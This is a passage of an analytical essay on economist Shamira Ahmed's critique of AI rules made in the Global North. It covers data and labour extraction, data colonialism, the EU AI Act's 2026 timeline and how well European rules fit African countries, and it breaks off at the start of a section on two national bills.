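# Shamira Ahmed's critique of AI rules made in the Global North and her case for inclusive governance

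## Shamira Ahmed and the texts that set out her critique

Shamira Ahmed is a South African economist and the founder of the Data Economy Policy Hub (DepHUB), a think tank in Johannesburg. She writes about AI governance, which covers the laws, standards, institutions and voluntary commitments that guide how people build and use artificial intelligence. Since 2023 she has criticised how the Global North (the richer, mostly Western countries) sets AI rules for the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania).

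Ahmed argues that technology companies in rich countries profit from precarious, low-paid work in poor ones. She also argues that Western governments and experts export their AI rules to places where those rules do not fit, and that the people most affected by AI, including Africans, have little say in making such rules. She makes all three arguments in *The white saviour industrial complex and global AI governance*, a short essay published by the European University Institute (EUI) in Florence in August 2024. She draws on colonial history and the record of international aid, but gives no figures on AI.

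### Career and posts

Ahmed came to AI through development economics. She was previously a senior researcher at Research ICT Africa, a digital policy research organisation. She worked there on the platform economy, digital trade, taxing digital goods and the implications of AI, according to a workshop biography from IÖW, a German institute for ecological economics. She holds a master's degree in international and development economics from the Australian National University and earlier degrees from the University of Johannesburg. She calls herself a quantitative economist in her first-person World Science Forum profile, *Ms Shamira Ahmed*, but her writing on AI governance contains little quantitative work of her own.

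DepHUB makes two different claims to being the first think tank of its kind. The broader one, in an announcement by the European Union's Digital for Development (D4D) Hub, is that it is "the first independent think-tank founded by an indigenous African woman in South ...". The narrower one, in Ahmed's World Science Forum profile, is that it is the first non-profit think tank founded by a black woman in South Africa that specialises in digital subjects such as data justice and AI for sustainable development. The narrower claim is easier to defend.

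The D4D Hub's late-2023 announcement named DepHUB chair of the hub's advisory group for civil society and academia, with Ahmed representing DepHUB. LAS Art Foundation's undated biography, *Shamira Ahmed*, also lists a 2023 Internet Society fellowship and a 2024 Policy Leader Fellowship at the EUI. OECD's speaker profile, also titled *Shamira Ahmed*, lists her as a member of expert groups at the engineering association IEEE and the UN's trade and development body, and of the Policy Network on AI (PNAI), a working group of the UN's Internet Governance Forum.

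### The texts

Her main texts on the subject are short, and she wrote several of them with others or on behalf of a group. In order of date:

- June 2023: Ahmed, Tobing and Soliman (2023), in *Why the G20 Should Lead Multilateral Reform for Inclusive Responsible AI Governance*, ask the G20 group of large economies to give the Global South a part in writing global AI rules. This policy brief is the longest early statement of her case.
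- June 2023: Ahmed (2023), in *Exploring Ubuntu as the ethical framework for an AI-based Just Transition*, a conference paper, proposes an AI ethics based on Ubuntu, an African philosophy of interdependence.
- February 2024: the D4D Hub (2024) published a statement that Ahmed prepared, as chair of its advisory group, for consultations on the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital cooperation that UN member states adopted that September.
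- June 2024: Ahmed and Maru (2024), in *AI can make African elections more efficient, but trust must be built*, discuss the use of AI in African elections. The article first appeared in The Conversation, according to a reprint in Stuff (2024).
- August 2024: the white saviour essay, her most direct text, appeared under her name alone.
- After September 2024: Partnership on AI's *Shaping the Future of AI Policy* is an interview with Ahmed that followed a forum in New York. Partnership on AI is a non-profit organisation that brings AI companies together with researchers and civil society.
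- April 2025: Ahmed and Constance de Leusse of Sciences Po, a university in Paris, wrote UNESCO's *Human Rights Centered Global Governance of Quantum Technologies*, a brief that carries parts of the critique over to quantum computing.

Ahmed also worked for PNAI from 2023 to 2025 and has served as its co-lead on AI and the environment. PNAI is a collective effort, so its positions are not necessarily hers.

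Ahmed seems to have added little to this critique since 2024. The quantum brief, which she presented at a UN forum in July 2025, is the newest text listed in her LAS Art Foundation biography, but it treats AI mainly as a source of lessons. No substantial text by her on AI governance from 2026 has come to light. The critique therefore dates essentially from 2023 and 2024, and it addresses the rules and forums of those years.

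### A critic inside the institutions

Ahmed works within the kind of institution she criticises. A European institute gave her a fellowship and published the essay in which she accuses Western academics and policymakers of crowding out everyone else. The advisory group she chairs is meant to urge the EU and its member states to address society's needs. UNESCO published her quantum brief, with the usual note that the opinions are the authors' own.

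Ahmed's tone changes with the setting. In the February 2024 statement, which she drew up in consultation with the group's other members, she endorsed the hub's five principles and asked for AI governance built on transparency, accountability, safety and equity. Six months later, in an essay of her own, she described the priority of Western norms over local traditions as "ethical imperialism". The two texts are partly compatible, because in the statement she also asked for projects that match the values of the communities they serve. The essay is harder to reconcile with the universal human rights on which both the statement and the quantum brief are based. In the brief, Ahmed and de Leusse write of values that "transcend borders", but in the essay Ahmed warns against imposing a single ethical perspective and does not explain which universal standards, if any, escape that warning.

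The positions Ahmed holds also complicate the complaint about exclusion. She is an African economist who chairs an EU advisory group, which is some evidence that outsiders can take part. That evidence is limited, because the group has no power to decide and one appointment doesn't show how many other people are missing. In the Partnership on AI interview, Ahmed asks for reform of the international forums so that poorer countries have an equal voice in them, which suggests that she intends to keep working within them.

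### Global Majority and the decolonial approach

The terms North and South are only loosely geographical. At a UN forum in May 2024, Ahmed drew on a report by the UN's trade and development body to describe Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan as a "core" that had gained enormously from each industrial revolution. She placed nearly everyone else on the "periphery", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Pioneering Responsible Global Governance for Quantum Technologies* (2024). Her core closely matches what most writers mean by the Global North.

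Ahmed and her co-authors called the rest of the world the "Global South" in the 2023 G20 brief. By the 2024 essay, she preferred "Global Majority" and "Majority world", which cover the same countries but emphasize their share of the world's population rather than their poverty. She does not always use these terms consistently. In the quantum brief, Ahmed and de Leusse worry that governance debates overlook the "global majority", yet they count India, Indonesia and China, which together hold more than a third of the world's people, among the countries already taking part.

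China is the hardest country to place in these terms. In the G20 brief, Ahmed and colleagues name China, the EU and the United States as the "AI Big Three", which shape global rules in their own interest. The essay a year later calls the dominant side the West or the Global North and does not name China. The brief's grouping seems better, because a country that builds its own advanced AI and promotes its own technical standards abroad belongs among the rule-makers, whatever its experience of colonialism.

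A decolonial approach to research or policy means examining how colonial history shaped who holds knowledge and power, and trying to undo the result. Ahmed calls her own version a "decolonial-informed approach". In the G20 brief, the approach mostly concerns institutions. It is meant to correct imbalances of power, build skills, and bring the expertise of people from the Global South into AI governance, for instance through a dedicated working group. In the essay, it also covers scholarship. Ahmed asks researchers to be reflexive about their "positionality", which means examining how their own background affects the questions they ask and the answers they accept. She also uses the phrase "colonial matrix of power", a term from Latin American theory for forms of control over the economy, authority and knowledge that outlasted colonial rule.

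### The white saviour industrial complex

The phrase "white saviour industrial complex" in the essay's title comes from the Nigerian-American writer Teju Cole, who coined it on Twitter and developed it in The Atlantic in 2012, as Nieman Reports' *Teju Cole on What Needs to Change to Better Cover Stories* recounts. He was responding to Kony 2012, an online video in which the American charity Invisible Children tried to enlist the public in the pursuit of the Ugandan warlord Joseph Kony. Critics already used "white saviour" for a white person who rescues supposedly helpless people of colour. Cole added "industrial complex", after the military-industrial complex, which made the criticism about a system rather than individuals. Opinio Juris' *Should We Resist the “White Savior Industrial Complex”?* (2012) reproduces a tweet in which he called it "the fastest growth industry in the US".

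Cole thought that American and European helpers often served their own emotional needs, and that aid organisations arrived with an agenda and did not ask local people what they wanted. In a passage that UUCSJ's *The White-Savior Industrial Complex* quotes, he also wrote that the well-meaning American sees hungry mouths and feeds them but misses "the patterns of power" behind each disaster.

Ahmed applies the phrase to AI governance without naming Cole, and her targets are Western governments, aid agencies, academics and technical experts rather than charities and their supporters. She argues that they present their own regulations and ethical frameworks as "golden standards", and that countries elsewhere end up with a "copy and paste" version. She most fears dependency. A country that imports its rules relies on outside expertise, develops less capacity of its own, and so has to look abroad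 again for the next set of rules.

This comparison suits some of her targets better than others. Development agencies that pay for digital infrastructure and AI policies in poor countries present their work as help, and Ahmed accuses many of them of keeping a colonial culture. The comparison fits the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, less well, because a legislature that regulates its own market is not trying to rescue anyone. Ahmed also describes a "race towards AI supremacy", but states in such a race act out of self-interest, which is nearly the opposite of the motive a saviour claims. Colonial powers often combined the two motives, so she may well be right about both. But she does not separate them, and the remedy depends on which motive is behind a policy. Consultation can improve well-meant but ignorant advice, though it will probably do much less about rules that serve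 the interests of those who wrote them.

Soon after Cole's essay appeared, a writer at Opinio Juris, a blog on international law, agreed that much of the white saviour complex was real but could not see what Cole wanted to do about it, and asked whether he would now side with American non-interventionists such as Ron Paul. This objection applies less to Ahmed, who ends with a list of reforms and wants better-directed funding and partnership from rich countries, not withdrawal.

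### The premise that AI is not neutral

Ahmed's comparison with aid rests on her view that AI systems are not value-neutral. She holds that the people and organisations that develop them bring their own values, beliefs and biases into the design. If most AI researchers come from a similar cultural or economic background, she argues, their outlook will tend to dominate, and the resulting algorithms may favour the kinds of data and decisions that agree with it and neglect others. When Partnership on AI asked her for the public's biggest misconception about AI, she named the belief that it is neutral and objective.

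It is hard to dispute that AI systems reflect some of their developers' values. Developers decide which data to train a system on, which languages it should handle well and which errors they can tolerate, and each decision involves a judgement about what matters. Ahmed makes the stronger claim that these values belong predominantly to the Global North, but the essay doesn't test it. It is also not obvious that the North has one set of values to pass on. Americans and Europeans disagree about privacy, free speech and how far the state should regulate business, and the G20 brief Ahmed wrote with colleagues describes international AI regulation as fragmented.

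Her argument about representation follows most directly from the premise. If values enter AI through the people who build it and write its rules, it matters a great deal who those people are. The argument also assumes that delegates from a region represent the values and interests of its people, and Ahmed herself doubts this when she writes about self-appointed "African voices" in South Africa.

Ahmed's argument about exported rules depends on extending the premise from machines to laws. Legislators also build in assumptions, such as how strong the courts are or what people expect of privacy, and these may not hold in another country. In the G20 brief, Ahmed and colleagues write cautiously that Western knowledge and values that function well in one environment might not function as well elsewhere, or might stop working once conditions change. This does not settle whether a particular rule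 fits a particular country.

The argument about extraction does not follow from biased design. A system with no cultural bias could still depend on badly paid work in one country and enrich shareholders in another. Ahmed bases the argument on a wider premise, stated in the Partnership on AI interview, that the uneven power relations behind many other global systems also shape the AI value chain, the series of steps from raw materials and data to a finished product. She returned to this idea when she presented the quantum brief in July 2025, telling the audience that technological transitions "do not happen in a vacuum" (Digital Watch, *Human Rights-Centered Global Governance of Quantum Technologies*, 2025). This claim is more about ownership, wages and trade than about values, and testing it requires economic evidence.

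## Who gains from AI: her argument about data, labour and minerals

No single text by Ahmed contains her whole economic argument. It has four steps, which she makes at different points in the G20 brief, the white saviour essay, the Partnership on AI interview and her work for PNAI:

1. AI needs labour, data and minerals as well as software.
2. Much of the labour and many of the minerals come from poorer countries.
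3. The best-paid work and most of the profits stay in richer countries.
4. The resulting gap limits who can adopt AI and who can shape its rules.

The second and third steps are clearest in the essay. Ahmed describes a "colonial supply chain of AI", in which Western technology companies extract value from workers in the Majority world. She adds that an "international division of digital labour" keeps the most stable and best-paid AI jobs in the West and sends the most precarious ones elsewhere. She puts both phrases in quotation marks, and her paragraph closely follows the abstract of Muldoon and Wu's journal article *Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power* (2023), so the evidence for this part of her argument is mostly theirs.

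Muldoon and Wu begin their account of how companies produce AI with mining, whereas most research begins with the collection of data. They draw on the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, who argued that colonial powers divided work by race. White people received wages and positions of authority, other people did forced labour, and the profits went to Western Europe. Muldoon and Wu think that AI repeats this pattern, with software jobs in Western technology hubs and mining, assembly and data labelling elsewhere. The idea was already circulating when they wrote. MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order* (2022) described a new generation of scholars who wanted a "decolonial AI".

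In the G20 brief, Ahmed and colleagues give a simpler reason for the third step. They expect the countries with the most innovators, shareholders and investors to gain most from AI, and countries that rely on labour and natural resources to fall further behind. This would be true even if every investor had acquired their capital fairly. The essay's claim that companies extract value from workers is stronger, because it implies that workers receive less than they should.

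The fourth step in Ahmed's argument comes from the Partnership on AI interview. Asked about the main barriers to AI adoption in Africa and the Global Majority, she blames international institutions and value chains "rooted in the historical and ongoing extraction of human and natural resources". Her claim covers centuries of trade and politics, of which AI companies are only the latest part.

### The generative AI value chain

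Ahmed made the argument more concrete in October 2024, when she presented a draft paper to a PNAI workshop. Her slides, *Environmental Sustainability & the Generative AI Value Chain* (Ahmed, 2024), divide the production of generative AI (systems that create text, images and other content) into six layers and list four environmental impacts: strain on critical minerals, energy consumption, water use, and pollution and waste. She says the burden often falls disproportionately on poorer regions that do not benefit equally.

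PNAI's final report, by Levy, Pajaro Velasquez and colleagues (2024), followed in December. Ahmed led the drafting of its environmental chapter, which covers AI's environmental impact layer by layer, with Mohd Asyraf Zulkifley of Universiti Kebangsaan Malaysia. The table below combines the chapter's findings with information on where companies build data centres and models, from The Conversation's *AI in Africa* (2025) and Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*.

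| Layer | What it supplies | Who earns most from it | Main physical costs and where they fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware | Specialised chips | A few chip manufacturers | Mining damage in countries such as the Democratic Republic of Congo and China; toxic waste from chip factories; discarded electronics |
| Cloud platforms | Rented computing power | Large providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Electricity and cooling water near data centres, mostly in the United States and China |
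| Foundation models | Large general-purpose models | Well-funded developers, mostly in the Global North and China | Electricity for training and running models, largely in the same places |
| Model hubs | Storage and tools for managing models | A few dominant providers | Electricity for storage and repeated updates |
| Applications | Chatbots and other products | Product makers, including newcomers | Electricity each time someone uses the product |
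| Services | Specialist advice and support | AI service companies and niche firms | Electricity for the computing behind the service |

The evidence for an unequal burden is strongest for hardware. Africa supplies 60% of the world's tantalum, a metal used in electronics, and Muldoon and Wu report that rising demand has polluted water and damaged ecosystems in the Democratic Republic of Congo. They add that the people closest to the mines often receive the smallest share of the minerals' value. Old hardware adds to the problem, since the world produced a record 62 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2022, according to Levy and colleagues, and official schemes collected and recycled only 22% of it.

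However, these figures cover all electronics, and AI's share is unknown. Levy and colleagues themselves link the surge in demand for lithium, cobalt and nickel to electric vehicles and renewable energy. A mine in Congo would probably cause much the same damage if AI did not exist.

Ahmed's argument applies less well to electricity and water. The United States and China have over 90% of the world's specialised AI data centres, so the local strain on power grids and water supplies falls mostly on people in those two countries. Carbon emissions do affect poorer countries through climate change, which many of them are less able to cope with. But nobody outside the companies knows how much AI contributes, because developers do not publish detailed emissions figures for their latest models. The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (2025), has called for standard metrics to allow comparisons. Some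 of the numbers in use are also weak. Levy and colleagues repeat an estimate from 2019, the year before GPT-3 came out, that training a model "like GPT-3" could emit as much carbon as five cars over their lifetimes.

The six layers also leave out most of the workers in Ahmed's essay. The chain starts with chips, so mining appears as an environmental impact rather than as a stage where people earn a living. Data labelling has no layer either. The services layer includes training and feedback, but as specialised knowledge that businesses buy. So the scheme is more useful for tracing environmental impacts than for working out who gets paid.

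Money leaves a country when its companies pay foreign suppliers for AI. A company in Lagos that builds a chatbot, for example, will usually pay a foreign cloud provider, and often a foreign model developer too. Levy and colleagues argue that this reliance on a few large companies makes it harder for smaller ones in the Global Majority to develop anything independently.

### Digital colonialism and three claims about data

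Critics often call this pattern digital colonialism, a term that scholars define in different ways. Salami (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, digital colonialism, and the implications for Africa's future development*, defines it broadly as the use of digital technology to dominate another country politically, economically and socially. The paper's narrower definition is the extraction and control of citizens' data, with or without their explicit consent, through networks that Western companies built and own. Other scholars write of "data colonialism". Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias use this term to argue that companies turn social life into raw material in rich and poor countries alike, and that technology elites in the United States and China benefit most.

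These definitions run together three claims that need different evidence and different remedies.

One argument is that companies take data without proper consent. Salami notes that only 36 of Africa's 54 countries had data protection laws in 2023, and only 26 had an authority to enforce them. Neema Iyer, who founded the Ugandan civic technology organisation Pollicy, says in an interview, Stanford HAI's *Neema Iyer* (2022), that humanitarian agencies have tested biometric systems on refugees, who may find it hard to refuse people they depend on for aid. But a local company or government could do the same, and the obvious remedy is enforced privacy law.

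Users can also agree to hand over data and receive little or nothing for it. Kate Kallot, founder of the Kenyan AI company Amini, complains in The Interview's *Kate Kallot, AI founder* (2026) that others extract much of Africa's data "for free" to train AI systems. The journalist Karen Hao told the AI Now Institute in 2026 that even calling poorer countries "data rich" encourages this. The remedy would have to be payment, taxation or a share of the profits, since better consent forms would not help.

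Dependence on foreign infrastructure is a separate problem, because it could continue even if every user gave consent and received payment. The foreign owner or supplier need not be Western. Iyer found that the Chinese company Huawei had built about 70% of Africa's 4G networks. Storing data locally solves only part of the problem. ACTS's *Data was never free* cites the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that lets American authorities compel technology companies to produce data stored anywhere in the world.

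Ahmed makes the claim mainly about infrastructure. In the G20 brief, she and her colleagues accuse China, the EU and the United States of trying to own and control the infrastructure, software and hardware that other countries need for AI. In the essay and the Partnership on AI interview, she complains about labour, natural resources and knowledge, and does not use the term "digital colonialism". She also worries in the essay that Western privacy laws may not suit other cultures, but does not accuse companies there of taking data without consent.

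The PNAI chapter that she co-led criticises dominant companies that "hoard vast datasets", leaving newcomers in the Global Majority without the data they need to compete. Kallot objects instead to how companies get the data. Both objections may be right, but Ahmed doesn't make Kallot's argument in her main 2024 texts.

### Data centres, wages and training data

Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but less than 1% of its data-centre capacity, according to The Conversation. Only about 5% of Africans with AI skills have enough access to the resources needed for advanced research.

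It is harder to say that the gains on the other side of this gap have gone to the West. Nearly two-thirds of the global digital economy is in the United States and China, according to Afronomicslaw's *The Informal Economy and African-Language AI in the AfCFTA Digital Trade Regime*. China holds 69.7% of AI patents and the United States 14.2%, Okolo and Raji report. Patent counts are a weak measure of profits, but these numbers are a further reason to count China among the dominant powers, as Ahmed and her co-authors did in the G20 brief.

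The best-known evidence on wages comes from Kenya. OpenAI hired Sama, an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco, to help make ChatGPT less likely to produce harmful content. Sama's employees in Kenya worked nine-hour shifts, reading and labelling descriptions of murder, torture and child sexual abuse. Muldoon and Wu, who rely on a 2023 press investigation, put their take-home pay at $1.32 to $1.44 an hour, depending on performance. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. Some workers said the material left them mentally scarred.

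The comparison with a Nairobi receptionist suggests that these wages were low even by local standards, especially given what the work involved, although defenders of outsourcing often argue that such wages are low only by American standards. Sama claimed to have lifted 50,000 people in East Africa out of poverty. That could be true even if its workers were underpaid, since an underpaid job can still be better than unemployment.

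One contract does not establish what data workers usually earn. These workers at least had employment contracts, unlike most people on the large online task platforms. Outside the United States, the largest groups of people doing this kind of work are in India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Indonesia and the Philippines, not in Africa. Many Americans also do this work, so the "international division" is less clear-cut than the phrase suggests.

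Labelling is probably too small a business to account for much of the industry's profits. Muldoon and Wu cite an estimate that companies spent $150 million on outside labelling in 2018 and would spend over $1 billion by 2023. That is little compared with what the largest AI companies spend on computing. Ahmed could reply that the bill is small because the pay is so low. That is a good argument about fairness, but it doesn't show that cheap labelling is the main source of Western wealth.

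The extraction argument is weakest on training data. Developers of the leading language models have relied mostly on text in English and a few other dominant languages, and African languages are nearly absent. Okolo and Raji likewise find that training data often underrepresents the Global Majority. If African data is scarce in these models, it cannot be one of their main sources. The argument fits social media and advertising better, since companies such as Facebook and Google collect large amounts of data from African users and earn money from it. The more common problem with language models is that they work badly for people whose languages the developers left out.

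### Objections and replies

Economists would object first to the comparison between data and minerals. Once a company has mined tantalum and shipped it abroad, nobody else can have it, but any number of people can use the same dataset without using it up. Iyer compares the rise of data to that of South African diamonds in the 1860s, but the comparison fails here. PNAI's own work depends on this difference. The draft chapter, the Internet Governance Forum's *Environmental Sustainability and the Generative AI Value Chain* (2024), favours the widespread use of digital public goods, such as open data and open AI models, which everyone can share.

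The reply is that companies can keep others from using their data even though sharing it would cost them little. A platform with years of records on African customers has an advantage that a new local competitor can't easily match. Open datasets don't remove this advantage, because the companies with the most computing power can make the most use of them. This reply seems right, but it changes the complaint from theft to monopoly, which competition law or compulsory data sharing would address better than paying each user. The objection doesn't weaken Ahmed's points about labour and minerals, since an hour of work can't be reused as data can.

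A more serious objection is that Africa's lack of electricity, skills and capital explains its position better than extraction does. Only 37% of Africans use the internet, compared with 67% of people worldwide. In low- and middle-income countries, an estimated 70% of children cannot read and understand a simple text by age ten. Okolo and Raji, who give these figures, also expect the cost of training a leading model to reach $1 billion by 2027, more than most research institutions anywhere can afford. A country with these shortages would struggle to build advanced AI even if foreign companies had never bought its minerals.

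Ahmed answers that these shortages have historical causes. Iyer describes how colonial economies produced goods for distant European markets and left weak institutions and poor links between local markets. She adds that money is still leaving Africa. Estimates of the continent's annual losses from tax avoidance range from $50 billion to $89 billion, more than it receives in development aid. Governments could have spent some of that money on power stations and schools.

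Colonial history clearly matters, but it does not determine whether a country catches up technologically. South Korea and Taiwan were Japanese colonies until 1945 and are now central to chip production. India, a British colony until 1947, is building considerable AI capabilities. Ahmed does not try to explain in her texts on AI why some former colonies caught up and others did not, so her claim that extraction is the root of the main barriers to adoption is plausible as part of the explanation but unproven as the whole of it. The disagreement over causes matters less for choosing remedies than for deciding who should pay for them. In the interview, she asks for digital infrastructure, training and support for local innovation, which is roughly what someone who blamed poor infrastructure and schooling would ask for.

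Foreign companies also bring benefits that people tend to overlook when they speak of "colonialism". Salami criticises large technology companies but accepts that they have improved internet access in places that had little of it. Participants in London Business School's roundtable *AI for Africa* (2026) thought AI could ease constraints on productivity and bring more people into the economy. In the G20 brief, Ahmed and her co-authors similarly mention opportunities for "leapfrogging", which means skipping a stage of development that richer countries went through.

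Critics reply that the benefits come on terms that users did not help set. Salami's example is Free Basics, a Facebook programme that gave people in developing countries free access to a limited part of the internet. It collected large amounts of data about their online activity and showed them mostly Western content. Whether they were better off depends on what they would have had otherwise. Someone with no affordable connection would probably have had no access at all, at least in the short run. The long-run harm is harder to judge because it includes local companies that never started, and neither Ahmed nor her critics have a good way to count those.

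## Do European AI rules fit African countries?

Ahmed objects to how poorer countries get their AI rules as well as to how they lose money. She opposes "copy and paste" regulation partly because of dependency and the imposition of a single ethics. In the white saviour essay, she also argues that Western "golden standards" assume institutions and priorities that the importing country may not have.

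Ahmed says in one sentence that AI regulations designed for the European Union may not suit countries with different governance structures or development priorities. She does not name the EU AI Act or say which of its duties would fail in which country. She also gives no example to support her worry about Western privacy laws. Her argument is plausible in general, but testing it means looking at the law itself and at what African governments have done with it.

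### Ethical pluralism and Ubuntu

Ahmed's alternative is ethical pluralism, the view that global rules should leave room for several moral traditions rather than rest on one. She wants AI governance "flexible enough to incorporate different ethical frameworks and values". She does not explain in the essay what a regulator should do when two of those frameworks conflict.

Her 2023 conference paper on Ubuntu, often translated as "I am because we are", gives a better idea of what a non-Western framework might contain. In the abstract, Ahmed applies Ubuntu to the circular economy, in which producers reuse materials instead of throwing them away. She describes communities as stewards of the environment, within a "circle of life" that connects all organisms. She argues that current AI falls far short of that standard because its developers answer to no wider community, often ignore indigenous knowledge,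 and compete for commercial and national dominance.

This approach would probably count different things as harm than EU law, which mainly covers risks from AI systems to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A regulator who followed Ahmed's version of Ubuntu might also object to a data centre that drained a shared river, even if no individual could show a personal loss. But the abstract contains no rule that a regulator could enforce, a common weakness in writing on Ubuntu. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) criticises many texts for praising Ubuntu as a way to promote care, solidarity and harmony without showing how it would lead to different institutions, or to different answers than existing ideas such as fairness.

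Ahmed also recommends the Ubuntu framework for sub-Saharan Africa "and beyond". Ubuntu is consistent with pluralism if it is offered as one tradition among several, but making it a standard for everyone would conflict with her own objection to exporting a single ethics. Even within Africa, Egyptians or Moroccans might not recognise a philosophy from the south of the continent as theirs.

### The EU AI Act in late 2026

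The EU AI Act sorts AI systems by how risky their use is. The table combines two European Commission sources, *AI Act* and, for the dates, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Risk level | Examples | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work or school | Eight bans in force since February 2025; a ninth, on AI that makes sexual deepfakes or child abuse material, since 2 December 2026 |
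| High | Credit scoring; software that sorts job applications; AI in robot-assisted surgery | Rules start on 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| Limited | Chatbots; AI-generated images | Most transparency duties in force since August 2026 |
| Minimal or none | Spam filters | No specific duties |

Separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025.

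The high-risk rules are the most burdensome part of the law, and most of them were due in August 2026. That July, the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The preamble to this law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), says that technical standards and national authorities were late and that compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a staff research note updated in October 2026. By that update, the bodies had published one of the standards for high-risk systems.

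The delay supports Ahmed's point about institutions. If EU member states struggled to set up the authorities the law requires, a poorer country that copied it would probably struggle more. The delay does not show a clash between European and African values, though. Some Europeans think the law is badly designed for Europe too. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticises the law's demands on high-risk systems as excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

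### Two credit-scoring firms in Nairobi

The spread of EU rules abroad is called the Brussels effect. It can happen because companies apply the rules worldwide or because other governments copy them, and the difference matters a lot to the companies affected. Suppose two firms in Nairobi sell software that predicts whether a person will repay a loan.

The first firm sells to a bank in Germany. The AI Act covers it just as it covers a German competitor because, as the law firm Cooley explains, the law applies globally to those who place AI on the EU market. Credit scoring is a high-risk use, so from December 2027 the firm will have to check its training data, keep records, tell the bank how the system works, make human oversight possible, and show that its predictions are accurate. It will also need a quality management system, meaning written procedures for building, testing and monitoring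 its product. Small firms and start-ups can use simplified technical documentation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Nobody in Kenya voted for these rules, but the firm can avoid them by not selling in Europe. If it does sell there, it may also give Kenyan lenders the European version of its software, since one version may be cheaper than two.

The second firm sells only to Kenyan lenders, so the AI Act does not apply to it, but a Kenyan law might. The Senate gave an AI bill its first reading on 2 April 2026, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026). The law firm Bowmans calls the bill's four risk categories "loosely modelled on the EU AI Act" and points out that the bill leaves the detailed criteria open, so the second firm can't yet know whether Kenya would treat credit scoring as high-risk.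 If the bill passes, the firm could avoid it only by leaving its home market. But Kenyan legislators could amend the law, and Kenyan officials would enforce it.

Ahmed's "copy and paste" complaint is about the second firm. Kenya's parliament can address it by changing any copied rules that do not suit Kenya. The first firm's problem is harder for Kenya to solve because it depends on access to a market that Europeans regulate, and on the cost of that access.

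### Where the €400,000 figure comes from

Critics often put that cost at €400,000. A 2026 report by the Lawyers Hub, a policy organisation in Nairobi, and AFD, the French development finance institution, repeats the number. It gives initial costs of €193,000 to €330,000, rising above €400,000 with annual maintenance, according to iAfrica (2026).

The figures are five years old and were not about Africa. They come from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues' *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which the European Commission ordered while it was preparing the law. The researchers estimated how much working time each duty would take and what that time would cost. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller reported that the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, then used the study to claim that a typical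 small or mid-sized business with a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000.

CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the original study, objected. In *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), its researchers explained that they had estimated the cost of an entirely new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. They suspected that the Center had added the highest set-up cost to one year's maintenance, which comes to €401,400. A second product would cost less than the first, and a company that already has such a system would not pay the full amount. European Commission staff said that most companies making AI already had one, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021).

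That last answer is less reassuring for a start-up in Nairobi, which may well have no quality system, so the high figure could be more accurate for it than for an established European firm. But an estimate based on working time should fall where wages are lower, unless the firm has to hire European consultants. Nobody in this dispute calculated the cost for an African company, and the estimates describe the 2021 proposal, which legislators have since changed considerably. The safest conclusion is that the cost could keep some small African firms out of the EU market, although a firm that sells only at home pays nothing under the EU law.

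### The case for shared rules

In *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules*, Musoni and Mabika argue for a joint framework that would promote "safe, transparent AI", protect human rights and reduce risks. They think the AI Act is a useful model for assessing how a high-risk system, such as biometric identification, would affect people's rights before anyone uses it. They also hope to open the European market to African products. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test a system under a regulator's supervision, could let African developers show that they meet EU requirements. This would help the Nairobi firm with the German customer, as would a Kenyan law that required much the same paperwork.

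Shared rules can also save small states a lot of work. Before the EU proposed its law, Renda and colleagues analysed 6,667 written answers and 408 position papers from a public consultation. Legislators then took three more years to agree on the text. A small ministry with a few lawyers cannot repeat that. Writing a policy at home does not guarantee quality either. iAfrica reports that South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026 after AI-generated references were discovered in it.

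Ahmed's worry about dependency is still a good reply to the argument about saving work. Copying a law takes little work, but enforcing it requires inspectors, technical staff and money every year. AFD itself describes implementation as the main challenge for African countries. A government that copies a law and then needs foreign consultants to apply it has saved less than it seems. But a government that writes its own complicated law will need experts too, and Ahmed does not show that imported rules create more dependence than equally complex local ones.

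Musoni and Mabika accept part of Ahmed's criticism. They report that some European companies in Africa put compliance with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, ahead of the laws of their host countries. Their recommendations are also fairly close to hers. They want African governments to set their own agenda and adapt European rules selectively, and they would include Ubuntu among the shared values.

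### Do African governments choose or imitate?

Sidney (2026) argues in *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices* that African governments already adapt rules in this way, using data protection law, public procurement and national strategies to shape AI for different purposes. Morocco keeps its data rules close to Europe's to attract European business. Egypt has put AI under a central national council as part of its development planning. On this view, African governments lack leverage over large foreign companies, and better-adapted laws would not provide it. iAfrica reports that about 45 African countries now have data protection laws and 39 have a working authority. At least some of their governments probably wanted these laws.

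The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which the AU's Executive Council endorsed in July 2024, is the main continent-wide document on AI, but it is not a law. Yilma and Wodajo (2025), in *Strategy as Governance*, argue that its primary purpose was to give African states a common position in the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact. Unver (2025), in *Democratic AI governance*, finds tools in it similar to those in the AI Act, such as certification bodies, regulatory sandboxes and industry codes. Unver argues that the Act gives citizens anywhere few ways to influence decisions about AI, and for that reason, rather than a cultural one, doubts that it should be a blueprint for Africa.

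Two national bills show more clearly what happens to European ideas in African law:

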